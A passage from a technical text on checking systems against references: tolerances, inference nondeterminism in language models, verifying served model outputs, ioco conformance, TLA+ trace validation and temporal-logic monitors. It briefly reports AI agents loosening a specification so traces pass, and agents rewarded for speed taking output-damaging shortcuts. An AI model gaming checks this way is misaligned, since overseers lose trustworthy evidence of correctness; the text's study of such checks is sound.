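| A burst of acceleration comes just before a burst of braking | The order may be reversed | The order is the same |
| The car brakes hard once | It may brake hard twice in quick succession | It brakes hard once |
| Speed stays below 3 m/s, but the comparison covers only position | No limit on speed | No limit on speed |

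Limits and deadlines carry over from the model to the real system if the model meets them with enough margin. Engineers have to show that the model keeps p above 0.05 m to conclude that the real car keeps p above 0. The speed limit in the last row does not carry over, because a position can jitter very fast without leaving a band 5 cm wide. These conclusions apply only to runs in which the system was close to the model.

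### When the reference disagrees with itself

A tolerance for the car makes little sense if the simulator gives different answers for the same input. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals. A simulator that divides its work among parallel processors may add in a different order on every run.

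A driving simulator built on a game engine may set the length of each physics step to the time the last frame took to draw, so the same test can produce a slightly different drive when the computer is busy. This can make the test flaky, meaning that its verdict changes between runs even though nobody has changed anything. Fixing the time step and the order of calculation removes much of the variation but often slows the simulation.

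If a simulator's results vary between runs, it makes sense to measure that variation before comparing a car with the simulator. Suppose 20 runs of one braking manoeuvre end between 0.31 and 0.35 m from the wall. With a tolerance of 2 cm, some of these runs would fail when compared with each other. The tolerance has to exceed 4 cm by some margin, because the next run may fall outside the range of the first 20.

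A single tolerance can fail when a random event splits the simulator's runs into distinct outcomes. Suppose a simulated pedestrian steps off the kerb in about half the runs, so the car stops either 0.3 m or 1.5 m from the wall. A tolerance wide enough for both outcomes would also accept a car that stopped at 0.9 m, which never happens in the simulator. A better check records whether the pedestrian stepped out and compares the car only with simulator runs in which the pedestrian did the same.

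### How rounding changes what a language model writes

The best measurements of how much a reference's output varies on the same input come from language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature 0, the server always picks the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

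Language models often give different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature 0. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which reached Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

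Thinking Machines Lab found that the same request can give different results because servers process many users' requests together in batches of varying size. The batch size affects how the software divides up long sums, and therefore how it rounds them. The cause was not parallel hardware finishing its work in a random order, which is a common explanation. The same batch always gives the same result, but users can't see or control which other requests are in theirs, and nobody records the batch.

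Choosing the highest logit means comparing finite-precision numbers, so it has the same problem as the braking cars. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) lists examples from two ways of running the same model. In one, after the words "Two-thirds of the remainder are to", the reference chose "her" by a margin of 0.25, while the other calculation had a tie for first place and chose "family". If rounding can move each logit by at most e, the leader may fall by e and the runner-up may rise by e, so the choice can change only if the margin is at most 2e. The right value for e is less obvious. On 5,253 calibration positions, *Vega-Fafnir* gives a noise bound of 0.375 to cover 99% of them and 1.375 to cover all.

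*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured how often a change of batch flips a token. Across five models and three sets of test questions, this happened at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. The count stops at the first difference in each run, because afterwards the model is continuing a different text. The model's stored intermediate results for earlier tokens stayed at a steady distance from the reference until the flip, when that distance jumped by a factor of 12 or more in every model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) did find that rounding errors grow as a text gets longer, but only moderately. So a long text diverges because it passes many near-ties, any one of which can change the text that follows, and the drift bound with a steady L describes this poorly.

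### Making the arithmetic repeatable

One response is to remove the variation, so that outputs can again be tested for exact equality. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the main calculations to be batch-invariant, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical. In a speed test, this increased one job's running time from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with a better version of one component. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a similar method. In 50 trials of one test, the method reduced the number of different outputs from as many as 18 to 1. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

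Making one request repeatable can slow every request on the server. *LLM-42* (2026) gives an example in which a server handling 11 ordinary requests produces 931 tokens per second. If one of them needs a repeatable answer, the whole batch has to use slower code, and output drops to about 415. *CoRun* (2026) avoids most of the special code by padding every batch to the same maximum size, so the calculation always has the same shape. Chu and colleagues keep the fast code and recompute only the steps with a small margin between the top two tokens. This made the output fully repeatable while recomputing 15% of steps for one model and 19% for another, but a third model needed almost 50%. They chose each margin threshold by trying several on a calibration set, so the top token could still, in rare cases, change at a step above the threshold.

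Exact equality also works only while the model, the software and the type of chip stay the same. Someone who rents a model from a company usually can't keep all three fixed.

### Re-execution on the served tokens

A checker can instead accept small differences from the reference and stop them from spreading. If the checker reruns only the prompt, one flipped token makes the rest of the text useless for comparison. So it gives the reference the server's output as well, and checks which token the reference would have chosen at each position, given the prompt and the server's earlier tokens. Machine-learning researchers call this teacher forcing. It is a resynchronised comparison with the served text as the observed state, so a flip causes one mismatch instead of hundreds. It is also fast, because the checker has the whole text from the start and can process all positions in parallel.

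Teacher forcing removes only the differences that spread from earlier tokens. In a small test in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), two versions of a model agreed on 16% of tokens even under teacher forcing. A change in calibration raised agreement to about 90%.

Above temperature 0, the checker also needs the random numbers used to pick tokens. A common method adds a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the temperature is 1, the logits of "stop" and "slow" are 5.0 and 4.6, and their random numbers are 0.2 and 0.7. The totals are 5.2 and 5.3, so the correct token is "slow". A server that rounded slightly differently might produce "stop", whose total is only 0.1 lower, while one that used other random numbers might produce a token whose total is 3 lower. A checker with the same seed can calculate this shortfall for every token.

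Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) built a test on that shortfall in *DiFR*. When the server and checker used the same seed, more than 98% of their tokens matched exactly. The researchers looked for servers that had secretly reduced the model's weights to 4 bits each, which saves money and lowers quality. Averaging the shortfall over 300 tokens separated these servers from honest ones almost perfectly. A single token provides very little evidence, because a slightly misconfigured server often matches on more than 95% of tokens.

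To set the threshold, Karvonen and colleagues ran the correct model on different chips and with the work divided in different ways, pooled the results, and accepted anything inside the pooled spread. This follows the rule of setting tolerances above the reference's own spread, but their results show that a tolerance this wide can hide real errors. For one of their three models, averaging the shortfalls did not reveal a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, because the pooled spread was too wide. When the server and checker used the same chips and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

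Someone also has to decide which implementations belong in the pool. For the same model, a widely used software library differed from the other implementations about as much as a server that stored intermediate results at reduced precision, which is one of the faults the test was meant to catch. Karvonen and colleagues left the library out of the main pool. They say the user must decide whether such a difference is acceptable noise, and more measurement would not settle the question.

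The token test has practical limits. The checker needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. The checker also needs the seed and the exact sampling method, except at temperature 0, where anyone with the weights can spot-check a server. But a dishonest company could evade those spot-checks by running the proper model only for requests at temperature 0.

### Comparing internal values

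Matching tokens don't directly show how the model calculated them, so some checkers also compare the model's internal values. Once every 32 tokens, Ong and colleagues store a 258-byte fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the last layer. They chose large values because rounding disturbs small ones more. The checker recomputes these values and counts the disagreements. Ong and colleagues set the limits on disagreement from errors they had measured. In their tests across different chips and software, the method raised no false alarms and detected every change of model, prompt or precision.

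Karvonen and colleagues report that this method, with one set of limits for all models, fails to detect subtler changes such as reduced-precision weights. When they fitted the cut-off to each model, the same fingerprints detected 4-bit weights from relatively few tokens, so the weakness seems to lie in the shared limits rather than in what the method compares. With fingerprints alone, a server could also write any text it liked, run the correct model over it and submit valid fingerprints. Using the seed closes this gap.

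*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using the fingerprints to check the work of untrusted computers that helped train a language model. Checking the work was up to 100 times faster than producing it. Checking only a random sample could save more time, since operators who can't predict which answers will be checked have reason to be honest about all of them.

### Checking a faster version of the same model

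The same kind of comparison can test a new version of a program against the old one. In *SpecPilot*, Li, Chai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents speed up speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks the guesses. An agent rewarded for speed may find a shortcut that damages the output. Requiring identical text would reject correct versions, because the original system itself differs from ordinary one-token-at-a-time decoding when the top tokens are nearly tied. Scores on test questions are too coarse, and did not change significantly when Li and colleagues planted a fault that raised the logits of every seventh token in the vocabulary once a text passed 2,048 tokens.

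Li and colleagues feed each new version's output back through the original system and measure the share of tokens that the original would not have chosen. For the original's own output, this share is 0.72%, which serves as the baseline. One rule rejects a version if its rate is more than half a percentage point above the baseline, at 95% confidence. A second rule limits large disagreements. At the points where the original first departs from ordinary decoding, the two candidate tokens differ by at most 0.232 in log-probability. Li and colleagues round this up to 0.25, double it, and reject a version that produces unexplained gaps above 0.5 more often than the original does. A gap of 0.5 means that the original assigns its own choice about 1.6 times the probability of the token it was given.

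Using both rules makes sense because a fault can be frequent and slight or rare and severe. A fault that is both rare and slight can still pass. A new version that changed one extra token in 300, always at a near-tie, would stay within both limits, and so would a server that resolved some near-ties in its owner's favor. As with the car that rolls 1 mm too far, each step would be within tolerance, and only a check on the direction of the errors could reveal the pattern. For a model that controls tools, the size of the gap is also a poor guide to the consequences, since the two nearly tied tokens may be two spellings of a word or the names of two different commands.

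## References that permit more than one correct action

A tolerance works when there is one correct action and the system's action should be close to it. Suppose instead that a car approaches a van parked in the middle of a wide road and may pass it on either side. The reference driver steers 10 degrees left, and the network steers 10 degrees right. With a tolerance of 5 degrees, the check raises a false alarm. If the reference is free-running, it then continues along the other side of the van, so the false alarms last for the rest of the manoeuvre. A tolerance of 20 degrees would accept both choices, but it would also accept everything in between, including driving straight into the van, as with the simulated pedestrian. The reference has to permit left and right as separate options.

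### Where the freedom comes from

A reference can be underspecified because its writers deliberately left a choice open. For example, they may not care on which side a car passes a van. Similarly, the RISC-V standard lets chip designers decide at which of several instructions a processor takes an interrupt.

A specification can also leave behavior open because nobody can predict the controller's surroundings. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes CCF, a Microsoft platform that keeps identical copies of a transaction log on several machines. The specification lets any machine time out and stand for election as leader at any moment, because it assumes nothing about how closely the machines' clocks agree. A controller may take any action that a specification deliberately leaves to it, but it must act correctly whatever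 happens in its surroundings.

Finally, a specification may omit a situation. Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning*, studied a commercial router's intrusion detector, which has five states. Its two requirements describe how it should move between Safe, Warning and Alert. They don't mention the other two states, Tending Warning and Tending Alert, so nobody can tell from the requirements whether the detector behaves correctly in those states.

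### Agreement as inclusion

When several behaviours are correct, agreement means inclusion. The reference must permit everything the system does, but the system need not use every permitted behaviour. For example, a car that always passes on the left agrees with a reference that permits passing on either side. The control envelope from the first section works the same way, except that a formula defines the permitted set instead of a list.

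Engineers sometimes also test the reverse inclusion, checking that the implementation can produce every behaviour the specification allows. In *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, Davis (2025) describes how a colleague generated 4,913 tests, one for every behaviour of a small specification for merging conflicting edits, and checked that MongoDB's code could follow each one. The tests exercised every branch of that code, compared with 21% for the handwritten tests. The reverse check made sense because the code was meant to implement every merge rule, whereas a car's controller doesn't need to take every action its reference permits.

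The best-known exact form of inclusion is ioco, short for input-output conformance. Here is a small specification for the car, with two inputs (an obstacle appears, the car is clear of it) and two outputs (steer left, steer right):

| State | Situation | Input covered | Output permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | In lane | obstacle → B | none |
| B | Obstacle ahead | | left → C, right → D |
| C | Passing on the left | clear → E | none |
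| D | Passing on the right | clear → F | none |
| E | Past it, on the left | | right → A |
| F | Past it, on the right | | left → A |

In words, a system conforms if, after any trace that the specification covers, every output it can produce is one that the specification permits at that point. Janssen and Tretmans (2019), in *Matching Implementations to Specifications*, write this as:

```
i ioco s   if and only if
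for every σ in Straces(s):   out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ)
```

Here i is the system, s is the specification, and σ is a sequence of inputs and outputs. "s after σ" is the set of states that s may be in after σ, and "out" is the set of outputs possible in those states. Straces(s) is the set of sequences that s covers. It includes sequences with pauses, because ioco treats the absence of output, called quiescence, as an output, written δ. A tester observes δ by waiting for a time-out.

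Applied to five cars, the definition gives these results:

| The car | After the trace | It can output | Permitted | Conforms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes on the left | obstacle | left | left, right | Yes |
| Picks a side at random | obstacle | left, right | left, right | Yes |
| Sometimes doesn't react | obstacle | left, δ | left, right | No |
| Never steers at all | obstacle | δ | left, right | No |
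| Keeps turning away from its lane | obstacle, left, clear | left | right | No |

The car that never steers shows why δ is needed. If only real outputs counted, its set of outputs would be empty, and the empty set is a subset of every set, so the car would pass. *Compositionality, Decompositionality and Refinement in Input/Output Conformance Testing* (2016) gives this as the reason for introducing quiescence. The last car shows that the permitted set depends on the history, since steering left after "clear" is correct if the car passed on the right.

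For systems that also move continuously, Mohaqeqi and Mousavi describe a version that requires inclusion for paths as well as outputs, but compares paths only under input signals for which the specification defines a path.

### Inputs that the specification leaves out

Suppose a second obstacle appears while the car is still passing the first. State C has no entry for this input. An ioco system must accept every input at all times, but the trace "obstacle, left, obstacle" isn't in Straces(s), so the definition places no condition on what the car does next, and it could steer into a wall and still conform. *Towards an I/O Conformance Testing Theory for Software Product Lines* (2015) explains that a system may respond to unspecified inputs with arbitrary outputs, which ioco testing never examines.

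Janssen and Tretmans show that an implementer isn't always free to do anything after an unspecified input, though people often summarise this rule that way. In one example, a machine must produce an output when someone presses a button, but the specification doesn't cover a press that follows a pause. A machine that ignored such a press would still fail, because waiting doesn't change its state, so it could ignore an ordinary press too. They also give a specification that no system can satisfy, because its rules for different combinations of pauses contradict each other.

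Whether behavior is unspecified also depends on the whole trace, not on a single state. If the specification could be in either of two states and only one of them covers the next input, ioco still requires the system's outputs to be among those listed for that state. *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement* (2019) describes a variant called uioco, which considers a trace only if every state the specification could be in at each input covers that input. This avoids failing a system for behavior that the uncovered state would have allowed, but it checks fewer traces.

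### Tracking every possible state

To apply this definition during a run, a monitor has to know which state the reference is in, and the observations may not settle that. The solution is to keep every state that could explain the observations so far:

```
possible = {start state}
for each observation x (an input, an output or δ):
    add every state reachable from possible by unobserved steps
    next = every state that a member of possible reaches on x
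    if next is empty:
        if x is an input: report "not covered"
        otherwise:        report a mismatch
        stop
    possible = next
```

Suppose the log sometimes misses the car's first swerve around an obstacle. The monitor then has to let the reference move from B to C or D without an observation. For a car that meets two obstacles, the run might look like this:

| Observation | Possible before | Effect | Possible after |
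|---|---|---|---|
| obstacle | A | A moves to B | B |
| clear | B, C, D | C moves to E, D to F; B is discarded | E, F |
| right | E, F | E moves to A; F is discarded | A |
| obstacle | A | A moves to B | B |
| right | B, C, D | B moves to D; C and D are discarded | D |
| clear | D | D moves to F | F |
| right | F | F permits only left | empty: mismatch |

The first swerve is missing from the log, but the car must have passed the first obstacle on the left because it later turns right. At the second obstacle, the car passes on the right and then steers further right, and no state is consistent with that.

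Allowing for a lost log entry also weakens the check. If a car meets an obstacle and doesn't react, the observations are "obstacle, δ". States C and D both permit δ, so the monitor treats this as a swerve whose log entry was lost.

For a continuous quantity, the set of possible states is a range. In the first section's example of a sensor accurate to 3 cm, the prediction puts the car between 0.82 and 0.88 m and the reading puts it between 0.77 and 0.83 m, so it must be between 0.82 and 0.83 m. If the next command is −1 m/s for half a second, the car should end between 0.32 and 0.33 m. A reading of 0.28 m is then a mismatch, because it puts the car between 0.25 and 0.31 m. A monitor that used only the latest two readings would miss this, because it would start from 0.77 to 0.83 m and predict 0.27 to 0.33 m, which overlaps the new reading's range.

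### Checking distributed software against TLA+ specifications

The largest applications of this method are in distributed software, where several machines cooperate by sending messages. Engineers often specify such systems in TLA+, a language that describes a system by its variables, their possible starting values and the actions that may change them. The program TLC explores the states a specification allows. In trace validation, engineers record a run of the real software and use TLC to search for a path through the specification that matches the recording.

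A log rarely records every variable, so Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, let the model checker TLC fill in the missing values. If T is the set of all behaviours that fit the log and S is the set that the specification allows, they accept the trace when S ∩ T is not empty, meaning that the specification allows at least one way of filling the gaps. Requiring all of T to lie inside S would be too strict, because T includes behaviours with absurd values for the unlogged variables. But the weaker test can accept a faulty run if some choice of missing values makes it legal. In the extreme case, a log that records only the number of steps matches almost any specification.

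Missing information also enlarges the set of possible states. If 20 machines could each be in one of two states, there are about a million combinations. Cirstea and colleagues measured the effect on a protocol in which a manager asks 16 participants whether they are ready to complete a transaction. For a valid trace of 90 events, TLC explored 91 states when the log held all the variables and events. It explored about 205,000 when the log held only the events and their arguments, and it did not finish within an hour when the log held only the event names.

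These figures are for a breadth-first search, which advances all the candidates together, like the algorithm above. A depth-first search follows one explanation until it fails and then backs up to try another. It needed 107 states instead of 205,000 because it can stop at the first complete explanation. For one CCF specification, switching to depth-first search cut the checking time from about an hour to less than a second. Depth-first search suits recorded runs better than live ones, because a live monitor that follows a single explanation must keep old observations in case that explanation fails, and it can't report a mismatch until it has ruled out all the others.

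The order of events may be uncertain too. *OmniLink* (Hackett, Wrench and colleagues, 2026) logs a start and an end time for each operation in concurrent programs. The checker keeps the order of operations that did not overlap, can try either order for those that did, and accepts the log if some order fits the specification. The method found a previously unknown bug in a published data structure, and the data structure's designers confirmed it.

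### What trace validation has found, and what it costs

Howard and colleagues list six serious bugs in the protocol CCF's machines use to agree on their log. All were fixed before they affected any users. Model checking and a close reading of the code uncovered two. The other four were found through trace validation, or after trace validation had brought the specification closer to the code.

One of the six bugs allowed a machine to delete log entries that the system had already declared permanent. The existing tests had triggered this bug all along, but they passed because their assertions, written for specific points in each test, were too weak to catch it. The same test runs failed under trace validation because it compares every logged step.

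Another bug first appeared as a mismatch that looked harmless. Each leader keeps a number for how much of its log a follower has confirmed. When a follower refused a message, the specification left this number unchanged, but the code could lower it. The team changed one line of the specification to match the code and explored the result with TLC, which found a sequence of 34 states that broke one of the main safety rules. A test on the real code confirmed the problem. The team would have missed the bug if it had accepted the code's behaviour as one more permitted option.

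Adding the logging took about a day. Getting most of the traces to pass took about two engineer-months, partly because the team had to build features that TLC lacked. A second, simpler specification took about one engineer-week. The checks now run automatically whenever someone changes the code.

*eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (2020) reports that two MongoDB engineers abandoned an earlier attempt after spending ten weeks on a single specification. Only one of the five handwritten tests they checked passed. A longer randomised test hit a known discrepancy after four steps, which left the remaining 2,683 steps unchecked. The engineers also spent about a month working out how to record a consistent snapshot of a server that does many things at once.

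To keep their description of one part of the database simple, the specification's writers assumed that there was never more than one leader, although the real system briefly allows two. For each discrepancy, the engineers could fix the code, change the specification, avoid the situation in tests, or edit the trace to make it appear to conform. They often avoided the situation or edited the trace because that was quicker, but they worried that the editing might hide a real bug. They had also considered logging only some of the variables, as the CCF team later did, but Davis recalls fearing that this would make the check too permissive. He still thinks trace checking is worthwhile if the specification and the code are close from the start.

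AI agents have since made the specifications much cheaper to produce. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) has coding agents read a system's source code, write a TLA+ specification of it and correct the specification until it fits recorded traces. It then searches the specification for violations of safety rules and tries to reproduce each one in the real code. Across 48 systems, it found 249 bugs, 207 of them new, at a median of $57 and 3.69 hours per system. Most of the bugs came from searching the specifications, while the traces mainly kept the specifications faithful to the code.

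### References that permit too much

Loosening the reference is always a tempting way to remove mismatches, because a reference that permits every action never produces one. Cheng and colleagues saw their agents do this. In one system, a follower should replace the end of its log only if that part conflicts with the leader's log. To make a trace fit, an agent changed the specification so that the follower replaced it every time. The traces then passed, but the new specification allowed a delayed message to erase an entry that should have been permanent.

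Trace validation stops the specification from becoming too strict, but it can't detect this kind of error because it only tests whether the specification allows what happened. Cheng and colleagues therefore also check each repaired specification against safety rules such as "no two machines ever commit different entries at the same position". The faulty repair broke that rule. These checks stop the specification from becoming too loose, at least for behaviour that the rules cover.

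The same check works for the car. If someone adds "no output" to the permitted outputs in state B to remove a mismatch, a search of the specification will find a path on which the car never steers around the obstacle. It also helps to log how many of the available actions the reference would have rejected at each step, because a thousand steps without a mismatch are weak evidence that the controller is correct if the reference would have accepted every alternative too.

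### When the reference does not cover a situation

If a second obstacle appears while the car is in state C, the monitor can accept whatever the car does next, reject it, or report that the situation is not covered. Ioco accepts any response here. TLA+ trace validation normally rejects a logged step that no action in the specification allows, even if the specification's writers never considered it. For example, Cirstea and colleagues checked a program in which a machine could send an ordinary message to itself. The specification did not allow this, so the trace failed validation. They note that changing either the program or the specification would fix the mismatch.

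Accepting by default risks missing violations in unusual situations, where a learned controller may have had little training. Rejecting by default causes false alarms, but may be the better choice while the car is driving if a safe fallback controller is available. For recorded runs, "not covered" is usually the most useful answer, because engineers can then see which part of the reference to extend.

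A monitor can return that answer only if the reference distinguishes omissions from deliberate permission. In the table for the car, a missing entry could mean "any response is fine", "this can't happen" or "nobody thought of this". Writers can avoid this ambiguity by adding an explicit entry wherever they intend to permit any response. A missing entry then always means that the reference doesn't cover the situation.

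The monitor also needs a way to resume, or one uncovered input will leave the rest of the run unchecked. For the car, it can wait until the sensors show an empty road and the car back in its lane, and then restart from state A. It should also count uncovered steps separately. Otherwise, if a second obstacle appears during 40 of 1,000 manoeuvres, a monitor that accepts uncovered steps might report 1,000 manoeuvres without a mismatch, although it fully checked only 960.

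## Monitors for rules that span several steps

Suppose a car must brake within one second of an obstacle warning, and its controller makes a decision every half second. If the car doesn't brake as soon as a warning arrives, it hasn't broken the rule yet, because it still has time. A monitor can detect a violation only by checking several steps together. A state table like the one in the previous section could include this requirement, but engineers would also have to describe much of the car's other behaviour. A formula in temporal logic can state this one rule without describing the rest, and a program can turn the formula into a monitor.

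### Writing the rule as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for checking computer programs in 1977, treats a trace as a sequence of steps. At each step, basic statements such as "warning" and "brake" are either true or false. LTL combines them with "and", "or", "not", "implies" (→) and a few operators that refer to later steps:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X a | a is true at the next step |
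| F a | a is true now or at some later step |
| G a | a is true now and at every later step |
| a U b | b is true now or later, and a is true at every step before that |

The formula G(warning → F brake) requires the car to brake at some point after every warning. But it sets no deadline, so a car that brakes an hour later satisfies it. With half-second steps, one second is two steps, and the rule becomes:

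```
G(warning → (brake or X brake or X X brake))
```

A formula that allows two steps for braking after a warning enforces a 1 s limit only while each step lasts half a second. If the computer stalls and each step takes 0.6 s, the formula accepts braking that comes 1.2 s after the warning. As *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains, linear temporal logic (LTL) constrains the order of observations but not the time between them. Metric temporal logic adds explicit time limits, so the rule becomes G(warning → F[0, 1 s] brake).

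### Safety and liveness

A safety property forbids something bad, such as a car touching the wall. Every violation shows up in some finite part of the trace, and nothing the car does later can undo it. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually. No finite trace can violate it, because the good thing might still happen.

The braking rule is a liveness property if it has no deadline. A one-second deadline makes it a safety property, because the violation is final if the car has not braked within one second of a warning. Some rules have both parts, such as "slow U clear", which forbids the car to speed up before the road is clear and also requires the road to become clear at some point. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in the 1980s that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek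 and O'Connor, 2026) gives a new, computer-checked proof of this result.

### From a formula to a monitor

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but a monitor has only seen a finite one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts:

- violated, if no continuation of the trace satisfies the formula
- satisfied, if every continuation does
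- undecided, if some continuations do and others don't.

The rule that a car must not move until its sensors are ready can be written "(not move) U ready", where U means "until". If the car moves first, the rule is violated, and if the sensors are ready first, the rule is satisfied whatever follows. Before either happens, a monitor with only two verdicts would have to report a success or a failure that hasn't occurred.

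The construction by Bauer and colleagues has five steps:

1. Take the formula and its negation.
2. Turn each into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that reads infinite traces and accepts a trace if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often.
3. For each state of each automaton, check whether the automaton could still accept some infinite trace from there, and mark the state if so.
4. Use the marked states as the accepting states of an ordinary automaton for finite traces. It now accepts a finite trace exactly when some continuation satisfies the formula, or the negation in the case of the other automaton.
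5. Make both automata deterministic, run them side by side and merge any states that behave identically.

If both automata accept the trace so far, the verdict is "undecided". If only the automaton for the formula accepts it, no continuation can break the rule, so the verdict is "satisfied". If only the automaton for the negation accepts it, the verdict is "violated". The finished monitor for the sensor rule has three states, one for each verdict.

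In the worst case, the number of states in a monitor grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. When Bauer and colleagues tried the method on formulas from a survey of real specifications, the monitors had about as many states as the formulas had symbols. Their software also avoids one of the two exponential steps by keeping a set of possible states during the run, as the algorithm in the previous section does.

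Another method rewrites the formula after each step, so that it always describes what the car still has to do. Amjad and colleagues proved that this gives the same three verdicts, provided that the program recognises every rewritten formula that must be true or can't be true. For the braking rule, a run might look like this:

| Time | Warning | Brake | What the car still has to do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
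| 0.0 s | no | no | nothing | undecided |
| 0.5 s | yes | no | brake at 1.0 or 1.5 s | undecided |
| 1.0 s | yes | no | brake at 1.5 s | undecided |
| 1.5 s | no | no | too late | violated |

This monitor never reports "satisfied", because the car might ignore a future warning. A faultless drive ends with the verdict "undecided".

The monitor doesn't need to remember the second warning while the first is still open, because braking at 1.5 s would answer both. If each request needed its own reply, the monitor would have to store every arrival time. Schwenger points out that no fixed amount of memory is then enough, since any number of requests may arrive within a second. The monitoring language RTLola rejects such rules, so engineers have to write an approximation. For example, a monitor might count a barometer's readings once a second and require between 9 and 11. Suppose 3 readings arrive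 in the first half of one second and 7 in the second half, followed by 7 and then 3 in the next second. Both counts are 10, although 14 readings arrived between the middle of the first second and the middle of the next.

### Rules that no finite trace can settle

If the braking rule has no deadline, as in G(warning → F brake), a monitor's verdict stays "undecided" forever. Whatever has happened so far, the car could still satisfy the rule by braking at every step from now on, or violate it by receiving a warning and never braking again.

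Bauer and colleagues call a formula monitorable if, after every finite trace, some further finite observation could still prove it true or false. They generated monitors for 97 formulas from the survey, and 43 of these monitors had only one state, "undecided". XiangShan's lost interrupt, described in an earlier section, has the same problem, because the RISC-V standard requires the bit to be set "eventually". Engineers can add a deadline of, say, 10,000 clock cycles, but the standard doesn't specify that number, so a missed deadline would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of a bug.

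A monitor may never reach a verdict, even on a monitorable rule. Suppose a car must either stay in its lane forever or eventually park, staying in its lane or on the shoulder until then. Parking would satisfy this rule and leaving the road would violate it, so a verdict always remains possible. But if the car never does either, the monitor reports "undecided" forever, even though driving in the lane forever satisfies the rule and driving on the shoulder forever violates it.

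Researchers disagree about what "monitorable" should mean. The loosest definition requires only that at least one finite trace settles whether the rule holds. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires that a monitor can detect either all violations or all satisfying runs. When checking a controller, detecting every violation usually matters most, and every violation of a safety property shows up in a finite trace.

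A verdict of "undecided" is often unhelpful for a recorded run that has ended. Amjad and colleagues describe a variant of LTL that instead gives a provisional verdict by treating the trace as complete. If the log ends with an unanswered warning, the rule is provisionally violated, though more data could reverse this verdict.

### Measuring how close a rule came to failing

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, applies the same operators to real-valued signals. Its basic statements are comparisons, such as p > 0.3 for the car's position, and its operators carry time intervals. STL also allows a numerical verdict called robustness, which is positive if the trace satisfies the rule and negative if it violates the rule:

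```
x > c at time t:        x(t) − c
x < c at time t:        c − x(t)
G[a,b] φ at time t:     the smallest robustness of φ from t + a to t + b
F[a,b] φ at time t:     the largest robustness of φ from t + a to t + b
φ and ψ at time t:      the smaller of their two robustness values
```

"Always" takes the minimum because one bad moment breaks the rule, while "eventually" takes the maximum because one good moment satisfies it.

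Suppose the car approaches the wall, gets a warning at time 0 and then backs away slightly:

| Time | Position | Speed | Position − 0.3 | 1 − speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 2.00 m | 2.3 m/s | 1.70 | −1.3 |
| 0.5 s | 0.85 m | 0.9 m/s | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 s | 0.40 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 s | 0.35 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 2.0 s | 0.60 m | 0.0 m/s | 0.30 | 1.0 |

The rule "stay more than 0.3 m from the wall for two seconds" is written as G[0,2](p > 0.3), and its robustness is the smallest number in the fourth column, 0.05 m. The rule "slow to below 1 m/s within a second" is written as F[0,1](speed < 1), and its robustness is the largest of the first three numbers in the last column, 0.9 m/s.

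Robustness shows that the car had only 5 cm to spare, while a yes-or-no verdict would treat this drive like one that never came within a metre of the wall. It also shows how much measurement error the verdict can withstand. If every position reading is wrong by less than 5 cm, the car still obeyed the distance rule. Engineers can use robustness to rank test drives, or to search for one where it falls below zero. *STeP* (2026) uses it to monitor robots and replan their actions as they carry out written instructions. A later section covers monitors that also forecast the signals to catch a violation before it happens.

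The size of the robustness value depends on the units, however. If the car must obey both rules, the combined robustness is the smaller of 0.05 and 0.9, which is 0.05 and comes from the distance rule. If the log records positions in centimetres, the two values are 5 and 0.9, so the combined robustness is 0.9 and comes from the speed rule. Changing the units doesn't change the sign, but it could change the ranking of test drives. Engineers can avoid this by dividing each margin by an amount they consider comfortable. Dividing by 0.1 m and 0.5 m/s gives 0.5 and 1.8, so the distance rule again determines the result. Choosing those amounts involves judging which near misses matter most.

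The minimum also depends only on the worst moment, so a car that comes within 0.35 m of the wall once gets the same score as one that stays that close for the full two seconds.

### A neural network on the runway

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and their partners used temporal rules to monitor a neural network that helps steer an aircraft along a runway. The network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. A simple conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer. The monitor, R2U2, evaluates temporal formulas on board and can switch to another component if a rule fails.

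He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, give several rules that need a history:

- A heading error of more than 10 degrees must not last longer than 10 seconds.
- The network's heading estimate may leave its normal range for less than 2 seconds.
- No more than three such brief deviations may occur within 20 seconds.
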